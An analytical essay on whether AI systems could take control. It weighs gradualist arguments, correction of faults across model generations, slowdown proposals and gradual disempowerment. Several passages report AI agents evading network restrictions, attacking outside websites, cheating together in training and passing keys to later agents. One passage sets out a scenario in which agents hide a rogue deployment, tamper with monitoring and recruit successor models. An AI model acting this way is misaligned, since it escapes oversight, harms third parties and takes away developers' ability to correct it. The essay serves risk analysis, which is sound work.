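Cotra's weaker milestone involves this kind of teaching. She imagines an AI population sustained by a thousand unskilled people who wear cameras and earpieces so that the AI can tell them what to do, while millions of robots do most of the physical work. Lee agrees that AI could run a society through people with earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, if those people were willing, though he hopes they would refuse. He thinks a thousand people is far too few and that it would probably take tens of millions, because the work is so varied and spread out.

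Employers might set up something similar for commercial reasons. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to watch manual workers through phone cameras and give each one real-time advice. They estimate that better workers, better-run firms and an influx of former office workers could together raise physical output about tenfold. Workers might accept this arrangement for the pay, and an AI system that later took control would then already have people following its instructions.

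Whether Cotra's number or Lee's is more accurate matters because a thousand people could live under guard on a single site, but nobody could secretly coerce 50 million people spread across every continent, many of whom would have chances to sabotage the work. Cotra says that once AI systems need only thousands or hundreds of people, a few coerced workers or willing defectors could make a takeover possible. But even 50 million people are only about 0.6% of the world's population, and the system would not need most of the others, except those who fed and looked after its workers.

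### Extinction and loss of power

AI systems' dependence on people is a better argument against extinction than against a takeover. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American, Vermeer describes a RAND study of whether AI could kill everyone with nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or changes to the climate. He and his colleagues concluded that an AI system would need four things: the goal of causing extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to get people's help while hiding its plans, and the ability to keep running without people. It would need the fourth because society would collapse well before the last survivors died. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and the system would have to find and kill them without human workers.

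An AI system could take control without meeting that last condition, and Cotra thinks it could plausibly keep control. The Existential Risk Observatory, which responded to the RAND study, argues that such a system would not rush to kill anyone and could keep people working until they had built the machines to replace them.

Until the replacements were ready, people could still hurt the system through strikes and sabotage, so they might be able to regain control. This period could last decades if Lee is right about robots, but only a few years if Cotra is. Chip plants and power stations are too large to hide easily, but people might not recognise them as preparations for self-sufficiency, since companies will be building the same automated plants for profit.

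## Does building AI in successive generations leave time to correct mistakes?

AI systems depend on people for their design as well as their upkeep. For each new generation, people choose the training methods, test the result and decide whether to release it. Many researchers think this makes an irrecoverable failure unlikely, because any system able to take over would have a long line of weaker and clumsier predecessors whose faults people would have spent years fixing.

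### The gradualist case

In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks complained that people who fear AI think like Hollywood scriptwriters, who add one astonishing invention to an otherwise unchanged world. He argued that before there were machines that wanted to get rid of people, there would be somewhat less intelligent and less hostile ones, and before those, machines that were merely bad-tempered or annoying. People would adapt the machines and their own surroundings along the way. Brooks also warned against assuming that exponential growth will continue. The storage on a $400 iPod grew from 10 to 160 gigabytes between 2002 and 2007. If it had then doubled every year, it would have reached 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256.

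Christiano gave an economic version of the argument in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). People usually do a thing badly before they do it well, so AI systems that are mediocre at AI research should appear before one that is brilliant at it. Companies would use the mediocre ones because they would be worth a lot of money, so the world would be changing visibly well before any system could overpower everyone.

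The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on institutions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish progress in AI methods from developing useful products and from getting people to adopt them, which can take decades. One of their examples is a program that American hospitals used to predict sepsis. Its developer reported good results, but an outside study found that it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors a great many false alarms. Experiences like this make hospitals careful. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a capable AI system gains power only when people give it power, so people have many opportunities to refuse.

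AI companies use a similar argument to justify iterative deployment, the practice of releasing models early and often. OpenAI says in *How We Think About Safety and Alignment* (2025) that it used to picture AGI as a single moment. It now pictures a series of steadily more useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

There is decent evidence that developers can correct some faults in later generations. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* describes a study in which Transluce, a group that evaluates AI models, tested chatbots on simulated users in distress. OpenAI's GPT-4o encouraged delusions in 82% of the conversations, compared with about 6% for the much later GPT-5.6 Sol. Some older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google explicitly endorsed suicide in 2 or 3% of conversations, while the current ones never did.

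But customers could see these faults, and lawsuits gave the companies a strong reason to fix them. Cheating on tests probably drives away fewer customers, and it has been harder to get rid of. In a recent study by the UK's AI Security Institute, every model tried to cheat at least some of the time.

### Smooth progress can be fast

The gradualist argument combines three claims: AI progress is continuous, it is slow enough for people to respond, and it will continue to require people. The first claim is the easiest to defend, but it does little for safety without the other two.

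Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI capability grows without sudden jumps and that a system would have to be about 1,000 times as capable as today's to take over, which is ten doublings. Suppose also that people need three months to find and fix the faults at each stage. If capability doubles every year, they have ten years, enough for 40 rounds of repairs. If it doubles every month, they have ten months, enough for three.

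The pace could also change. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, the ten doublings take about four and a half years. But the last three take only six months in total, so people would have time for just two more rounds of repairs as the systems became dangerous.

AI progress has looked somewhat like this. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, and noted that there had been no very large jumps. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) put it at about 3.6 months, or 110 days. Time horizons grew a little over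 threefold a year at the historical rate, compared with tenfold at the latest rate.

These figures come mostly from software tasks, and they don't measure how close a system is to being able to take over. The doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% whatever the assumptions. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

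Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles over a single year. Even this would seem very fast to most people, since doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now.

Narayanan and Kapoor have also limited their claim. In late 2025, they and members of the AI Futures Project published a list of shared views in Asterisk. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a strong form of AGI, and that such a system would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. The gradualists' best-known paper therefore gives little assurance that the most dangerous systems will come slowly.

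Cotra told 80,000 Hours that people who expect AI to bring slow change point to the last 150 years, when growth in the richest economies stayed near 2% a year despite electricity, television and computers. Those who expect fast change look back 10,000 years and see growth accelerating, from perhaps 0.1% a year in 3000 BC. She added that the two groups may want similar things. Many people who want to speed AI up expect its benefits to take 50 or 100 years to spread and would like to cut that to 35, while people who fear a catastrophe expect the upheaval to take anywhere from a week to five years and would like to stretch it to ten.

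### Do AI companies still need their researchers?

Researchers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI systems doing all the research that goes into their successors. If that happened, developers might no longer understand what they were building. Amodei thinks that no AI system can yet build its successor without human help, but that one may be able to soon.

The best evidence that people are still needed comes from Google DeepMind. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress and said about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. But The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains in an interview published on 29 November. Perhaps AI had begun to speed up the lab's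 work in the weeks between, or perhaps Kavukcuoglu meant any use of AI in building AI.

The 88% figure is also less informative than it seems, because it measures the share of changes that involve people, not how much time people spend on them. Suppose each change used to take a person an hour, and 12% now take no human time. If the other 88% still take an hour each, the same staff can make 1.14 times as many changes. If they take six minutes each, the staff can make about 11 times as many.

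In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that when it gave its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they completed 46% without help, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

Outside evaluators have looked most closely at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence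 METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

It is easy to read too much into other measures. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that Anthropic's typical engineer produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier. But if coding once took half of an engineer's time and became eight times faster, the whole job would be only about 1.8 times as fast. One contributor to a discussion of an analysis by METR's Thomas Kwa similarly argued that, in product development, easier coding lets people test more ideas, but good ideas turn up about as often as before.

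AI systems are still weak at judgement. For its November tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said this did not surprise him. Companies can train a model on coding and mathematics by checking its answers automatically, but it may take months to learn whether a choice of research direction was right.

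People still seem necessary to AI research at the end of 2026, mainly to decide what to try and to judge the results, though they do less of the routine work. This supports the gradualists. But someone who approves hundreds of changes without time to read them is needed only as a formality.

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to give AI systems more and more of the safety work too. Checking everything these systems do slows progress, but if people stop checking, they may be giving the systems the power to take over.

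### Can people find a fault before the next generation arrives?

Goldstein says new AI models come out every four months on average. For each generation to serve as a trial for the next, people would have to find a serious fault in one model, understand its cause and change the next model's training within roughly four months.

OpenAI's agents first tried to get around the company's network restrictions on 8 May, more than ten weeks before OpenAI understood what was going on. In July, the company took nine days to connect the attack on Hugging Face with its own agents, a short time compared with four months. The outside investigators published their account on 26 August, 110 days after the agents' first attempt, which is also how long time horizons take to double at METR's latest rate.

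Other incidents took as long or longer to come out. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, a repository of software packages, in May (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'*). Researchers have found at least ten more websites that the agents used for unauthorised messages. These delays are how long the public took to learn of the incidents, and OpenAI may have known about some of them much earlier. Still, other companies can't correct the same fault in their own models until they hear about it.

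Generations also overlap, because developers often start training a successor while they are still learning how the current model behaves. July's research model picked up its tendency to cheat in training runs where nobody had realized that agents were cheating together. If people need ten weeks to understand a fault that appears on the day of release, they have only about seven weeks left before the next release, and much of the successor's training may already be over, though they could still delay its release. So the number of model generations is only an upper limit on how many lessons people learn in time to use them.

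### Cotra's succession argument

All of this assumes that faults stay where they are until people find them. Cotra's account of how the July incident could have been worse describes a fault that spreads from one generation to the next:

1. Agents set up a hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company.
2. They tamper with the security and monitoring systems that might reveal it.
3. The company suspects nothing, and goes on supplying computing power and training better models.
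4. The agents draw the new models into the group and try to make sure that they share its aims.
5. The new models hide the deployment better, and the company gives them more of its work, until the agents control how it develops AI.

Cotra suggests that by then governments and armies may depend on the company's systems, which would give the agents a way to seize power by force. Her six-month forecast covered only the first step, setting up the hidden deployment.

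In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a similar trick for hiding a back door in a compiler, the program that turns human-readable code into something a computer can run. Programmers use each version of a compiler to build the next. Thompson's altered compiler added a back door to the login program, and whenever it built a new compiler, it added the same alteration. He could then delete the malicious lines from the source code. Anyone who read the code would find nothing wrong with it, but every later version of the compiler would still add the back door.

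If a faulty AI can protect its fault like this, having many generations helps much less. Suppose people have an 80% chance of finding a fault in each generation. If the chances are independent, the fault has a 0.03% chance of surviving five generations. But if each generation hides the fault well enough to halve the chance of finding it, from 80% to 40% and so on down to 5%, the fault has an 8% chance of surviving.

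A fault could also spread from one generation to the next without anyone intending it. Anthropic warned in June 2026 that the rare misalignment in current models could compound as those models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control. For example, a model with a slight tendency to cheat might write practice tasks that reward its successor for cheating.

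One reply is that rogue agents would face an alignment problem of their own. Developers can't reliably give a model the goals they want, so a hidden group of agents using stolen computing power may not be able to either, and a successor with different goals might report them. This reply is good for models trained from scratch but weaker when the new model is a modified version of the old one. The agents might also be able to cooperate without shared goals. In July, agents that had started on separate tasks cooperated after reading one another's notes.

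Another reply is that developers can use independent checks. The standard defence against Thompson's trick, which the computer scientist David A. Wheeler worked out in detail, is to build the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then use the result to build the same code again. Developers then check whether the final program exactly matches the suspect compiler. AI developers could likewise have an older model, or one from another company, review the training data and code for a new model. But two training runs rarely produce identical models, so a mismatch between them might not be a sign of tampering.

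A rogue deployment also needs computing power, and using it leaves traces. A company that could account for all its chips would have a good chance of finding such a deployment, provided the agents had not falsified the records.

It is unclear how close the July agents came to this. The outside investigators did not cover the agents' break-in at one of OpenAI's research clusters. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Platformer, said public evidence could not rule out that agents had set up a lasting deployment or even copied out their own weights, though he doubted that they had. Agents running a different model did use keys that earlier agents had left behind, which is a small kind of inheritance.

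The weakest point in Cotra's argument is probably the assumption that agents could evade a company's monitoring long enough to influence a successor. The July agents would have needed to stay hidden for months, but they crashed a service and set off alarms. Later agents may be more careful, so the gradualist case depends a good deal on whether monitoring improves faster than agents' ability to evade it.

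### Pacing the frontier

Slowing AI development would give people more time between generations. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI capabilities might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 names and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the statement.

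The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, in case one becomes necessary, without asking anyone to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The reason for the request is that AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). Every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but each would gain by carrying on while the others waited.

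Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can verify its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law would otherwise prevent it.
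- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Amodei thinks the 2023 proposals to pause AI made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compares studying the alignment of those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models, and he believes even an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

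In November, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei proposed a "speed limit" that would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. It has also delayed its next big training run by at least six weeks, which Amodei says freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

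Critics think these measures would provide too little time. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) both estimate the delay using the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), from the same project, favors limiting how much computing power a company may use to make its models more capable, with independent auditors checking the figures.

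| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks before full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days before superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months before full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | 126 days before superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
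| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | About a year before very rapid self-improvement | Larsen and Dean |

The estimates are very uncertain, and those for waiting periods are not independent, because they rest on the same model. Waiting achieves so little because research continues in the meantime with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. If the old model makes research 2.5 times as fast and the new one makes it 3 times as fast, a 60-day wait sets the company back by the equivalent of 30 days of unaided work. It can make that up in ten days with the new model.

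A waiting period could still be useful by giving people time to find faults. Fourteen days is longer than OpenAI needed to recognise its own agents in July, and 90 days is longer than the ten weeks between the agents' first attempt to get online and that discovery. People would have to test the model hard during the wait, in conditions where its faults show up. The rule also restricts only what the company does with the model, so agents in a rogue deployment would not wait 60 days before starting work on their successors.

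Some critics want to stop rather than slow down. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, likens the situation to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and says Anthropic's 14 days amount to slowing to 85 km/h. Others object to any slowdown, including some investors who dismiss the talk of pacing as an attempt by the leading companies to win regulations that would protect them from competitors. A leading company would naturally want such regulations, but that doesn't explain why so many of these companies' employees signed, and it has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

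Amodei and his critics disagree most seriously about how much time people need. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts the first claim more than he argues for it. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. Rodriguez and Cox describe an AI Futures Project scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040.

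Any such agreement would be hard to verify. Anthropic's June report, which Goldstein quotes, observed that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that anyone who continued in secret could take the lead. It also noted that earlier arms-control regimes took decades to build.

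## Can control be lost for good without any single lapse?

People could lose control even if every AI system did roughly what its owners asked. Companies, voters and governments might hand over one decision after another, each for a good reason, until they could no longer take them back. Nobody would have broken a rule, so nothing would trigger a warning. Slower development would give people more time to find faults in AI systems, but this kind of loss wouldn't depend on a fault.

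People could stop a gradual loss of control at any point, which makes it sound safer than a sudden takeover. Whether they could also reverse it depends on what they had given up by then.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second is that these institutions cannot run without people, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason matters more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an institution that didn't need people.

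People earn wages and spend them, and companies make what people want to buy. Pay for work has stayed at around 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI systems do most jobs better and more cheaply, wages shrink, and companies have less reason to make things for people who used to live on wages. A company that insists on human oversight may lose to a competitor that doesn't. Students and employers also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, sometimes long before it can, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes the replacement necessary.

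Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A state funded by taxes has a reason to educate its citizens and keep them productive, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, which can ignore most of its citizens as long as it pays off the army and the elite. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to draft laws and even to explain what they meant.

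Culture has a cruder safeguard, in that ideologies that ruin their believers tend to die out with them. If AI systems can write, spread and respond to ideas among themselves, an ideology could thrive no matter how much it harmed people.

These three systems may not correct one another. Suppose wages collapse and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can eat, but they now depend on the government, which no longer depends on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden". The companies can also spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising, so a change in the economy also changes politics and culture.

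Kulveit and colleagues argue that either of two outcomes could become permanent without any AI system plotting to seize power. In the first, relative disempowerment, people are richer than today but have little say in what happens. In the second, absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford land, energy or food, because AI systems use these resources more profitably.

There is good reason to expect the pressure on institutions to weaken, but the claim that little else would hold them in place is less convincing. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one since. Oil wealth seems to do the most political damage where institutions were already weak, so countries with strong courts and parliaments might resist for a long time. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its army and ministries, so the comparison may not hold for a country where AI could do that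 work.

### Slow endings and abrupt ones

Christiano had described a similar decline in *What failure looks like* (2019), with two possible endings. In the slow one, organisations use AI to pursue whatever they can measure. For example, a police force uses AI to reduce reported crime, and the system succeeds partly by learning to discourage complaints. At first people notice such tricks and choose better measures. Later the tricks become too complicated for people to follow, and people rely on AI to find better measures too. Many people sense that something is wrong, but there may never be a time when everyone agrees, because most people are also getting richer.

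In Christiano's abrupt ending, some AI systems seek influence for its own sake and behave well because that gains them influence. Occasionally one misbehaves and people deal with it. But as people hand over more work to automated systems, they eventually become unable to recover if many of those systems fail at once. The influence-seeking systems then have less reason to keep behaving well. Christiano expects the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when a few failures could set off others. He also worries that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would warn them.

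This links the gradual view to the argument that one failure could be final. If people slowly lose the ability to recover, an ordinary lapse could become permanent. In the model of repeated lapses, growing dependence on AI raises the share of lapses that people fail to recover from, even if lapses become no more frequent and AI systems no more capable.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the two views the decisive and accumulative hypotheses. On the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms weaken a society until some trigger, perhaps a modest one, causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. In her illustration, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated videos have made public debate almost impossible,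 people censor themselves because they assume someone is watching, and networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids. Society could probably cope with any one of these problems. It also partly recovers between shocks, so the decline may be hard to see.

Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in collapse, whereas the disempowered society that Kulveit and colleagues describe might be orderly and rich. A collapse could also stop the AI systems, because they would lose the power stations and chip factories that keep them running. People would then have lost control without any AI system gaining it. Chin and colleagues think this is entirely possible, since disruption alone can prevent people from reaching their goals.

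### Do people lose skills when they rely on AI?

The most discussed field evidence on deskilling (losing an ability through lack of use) comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out suspicious spots, and compared procedures done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

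Nobody assigned patients to the two periods at random, so something other than lost skill may explain the drop. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how many adenomas a doctor will find. Neither the number of adenomas per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had become worse. An earlier randomised trial found that this type of AI did not improve detection.

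Other colonoscopy research suggests the opposite. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared the later independent work of six doctors and found better results among those who had trained with AI. The group is tiny, but *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a separate study, also describes that study's results as reassuring. By pointing out growths, the tool may teach beginners what to look for.

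Experiments give clearer results, although they cover much shorter periods:

- In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 585 people solved fraction problems, about half of them with AI help at first. Once the help was gone, the AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%, a small but statistically significant difference.
- *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) used logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who never asked. Since people chose whether to ask, weaker players may simply have asked more often.
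- *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) compared 111 people who had AI help in a game with 100 who did not. The helped group finished with about 27 of the 64 discs while they had AI, against 22 for the others, but had no reliable advantage afterwards. Even so, they rated their own unaided play more highly than the others did.

If people also overrate themselves at work, they may not notice that they are losing a skill. The puzzle study suggests that managers could overrate them too, because people's scores with AI overstated what they could do alone.

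The losses are not inevitable. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that they depend on how people use an assistant, and that an interface can discourage people from simply taking its answers. That may preserve what they learn, although making them better than people who never used AI is harder. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, describes people who got complete scripts for personal decisions and apparently followed them word for word. In the study's feedback data, conversations with the potential to disempower users became more common over time, but the reasons are unclear.

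None of these studies lasted long enough to show the effects of decades of reliance. Over decades, never learning skills probably matters more than forgetting them, because a doctor can practise a skill that has weakened but needs a teacher to learn a new one.

### Going back to manual operation

Cyberattacks have forced some organisations to work without their computers at short notice. In December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours. They kept running parts of the network manually during the months it took to repair the control centres. They could do this because the equipment still had manual switches and the staff knew how to use them.

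In May 2021, Ireland's public health service shut down its computers nationwide to stop an attack by ransomware, software that locks up data until the victim pays. Hospitals went back to pen and paper and cancelled many appointments. The attackers handed over the key to the data within a week, but the health service needed about four months to restore all its servers. Hospitals could stay open using paper because doctors and nurses could still diagnose and treat patients themselves.

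In both cases the computers mainly carried information and commands, and people still had the expertise. An AI system that had taken over the diagnosing would leave a bigger gap.

### A hospital system over fifty years

Chin and colleagues list four things that anyone needs to stay in control. People must be able to set and change goals. They need a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. They need enough capacity to cope with whatever goes wrong. And the parts of the system must work toward roughly the same goals. An imaginary national hospital system can show how each of these might disappear over two human generations.

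Suppose the health system starts with 20,000 doctors who each work for 40 years, so 500 retire every year. In year 0 it adopts an AI that diagnoses patients and chooses treatments. Hospitals then need fewer doctors and hire only 250 a year, none of whom ever treats patients without the AI. Suppose also that the country needs 10,000 doctors who can work alone to provide basic care if the AI fails, and that each such doctor can train one colleague in two years. These numbers are invented.

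| Year | Doctors in work | Doctors who have worked without AI | Time needed to have 10,000 who can |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 | None |
| 10 | 17,500 | 15,000 | None |
| 20 | 15,000 | 10,000 | None |
| 30 | 12,500 | 5,000 | 2 years |
| 38 | 10,500 | 1,000 | About 7 years |
| 50 | 10,000 | 0 | Nobody is left to teach |

For the first 20 years, half of the veterans' working lives, the country could switch the AI off and manage with no recovery time. After that, the time needed to recover rises faster and faster, even though the decline is steady. A minister who checked only whether the country could cope today would see no problem until year 20. The table is optimistic because it assumes that the veterans remain as good as ever.

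The health system also loses its spare capacity. If the AI allows half as many doctors to treat twice as many patients, each doctor in year 50 treats four times as many as in year 0. Even if all 10,000 doctors could suddenly work without the AI at the year 0 pace, three-quarters of the patients would go untreated. Hospitals would probably also have closed the wards and laboratories that the AI made unnecessary.

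Legal authority might change less noticeably. In year 0, any doctor can overrule the AI. The AI is usually right, so by year 20 courts may treat overruling it as negligence whenever the patient dies. By year 50 the law may require the AI's approval for every prescription. Parliament could repeal that law in a day, but doctors would still not know how to prescribe without the AI. Authority is the easiest of the three to restore, but restoring it alone achieves the least.

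People also need to know that something is wrong. If the AI compiles the statistics on waiting times and deaths, ministers are judging it by its own figures. Even an honest AI could mislead them, for example by recording deaths in a way that leaves out a kind of error it does not recognise.

Suppose the AI starts recommending a slightly wrong dose of a common drug. In year 5, doctors notice because they would have prescribed something else, and the hospitals switch it off for a month while engineers fix it. In year 45, doctors no longer have their own opinion about the dose. If an outside researcher discovers the fault, the minister has to choose between a system that harms some patients and almost no system at all. The fault is the same in both years, and the AI never resists correction. But in year 45, regaining control by switching the AI off could kill more people than leaving it on.

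The country could prevent much of this by having some doctors always work without AI and train their own replacements. If 500 of its 10,000 doctors did so, it could again have 10,000 able to work without AI in about nine years. With 2,000, it would take under five. Neither is quick enough for an emergency, but the skill would survive. However, every year these doctors would cost more and treat their patients less well than doctors who use AI, while the benefit would come only if the AI failed. A hospital under pressure to cut costs would be tempted to get rid of them, as Kulveit and colleagues would predict.

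The hospitals could also replace a faulty AI with one from another company, which would save the patients but leave the country just as dependent on AI. A trustworthy AI could teach doctors to work without it. The country could also bring in doctors from abroad, so the loss would be permanent only if nearly every country had become dependent too.

### Would people let it happen?

Some scholars doubt that most countries would follow the same course. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes societies that slide towards disaster without anyone fighting back, and that their feedback loops only make things worse, whereas historically people have formed movements, passed laws and changed their minds. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike over AI in 2023.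 Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules.

This is a good criticism of any forecast of a smooth decline, but resistance may fail. Jedlička grants that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues think AI surveillance could make protest much harder, and Christiano expects countries that slow down to fall behind economically and militarily. Jedlička also warns that AI could lead to organised conflict between those who profit from it and those who lose by it, though he does not rule out a more harmonious outcome. Christiano expects the abrupt ending to come at a vulnerable moment, and a serious conflict might be one, so resistance could either stop the decline or trigger that ending.

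Societies sometimes reverse deep dependencies. Russia supplied more than 40% of the European Union's pipeline gas imports in 2021 and about 8% in 2023. The change was very expensive, but possible because Norway, the United States and others had gas to sell. The US Navy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in the 2000s, then brought the training back about a decade later, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. By then, there were still people who knew how to do it. Both examples suggest that a dependency is reversible as long as an alternative exists somewhere, which would be true of the hospital system until about year 40.

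*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which Davidson describes as rough notes, raises different objections. If AI systems follow their owners' wishes, he argues, the owners will still collect the profits and can have the AI invest them. People with money will still decide what culture gets made, and leaders of governments and AI companies will have truthful advisers to warn them if they are about to lose power. He therefore expects a small number of people to end up with power, and thinks it about ten times less likely that everyone would lose it despite well-aligned AI. He adds that handing decisions to a more competent and less selfish AI could increase people's effective control, much as a good lawyer helps clients get what they want.

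Kulveit answered that people can keep formal power after losing real power. The British tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but the king has no say in how the government spends it. AI systems that serve a state might likewise serve the institution and not the person nominally in charge. Another participant objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly, since Parliament's side executed one and drove another from the throne. By that analogy, a few violent AI takeovers would have to happen before other countries surrendered peacefully. The history seems to fit a sudden takeover better than a gradual one, but Kulveit's argument requires only that someone can keep a title after losing its power.

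If a few hundred owners directed all the AI systems, as in Davidson's scenario, somebody would still be in control, so this would not be a loss of control in the strict sense. But everyone else would have lost control, and might find it as hard to recover as if the AI had taken it.

Giving each person a loyal AI might help prevent this. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that it would help only slightly, because states and corporations also pursue their own goals. In its hypothetical example, individuals now hold 60% of the world's power to act, and corporations and states hold 20% each. If AI doubled individuals' power but multiplied that of corporations and states by ten, individuals' share would fall to about 23%. The result depends on those multipliers, which nobody knows.

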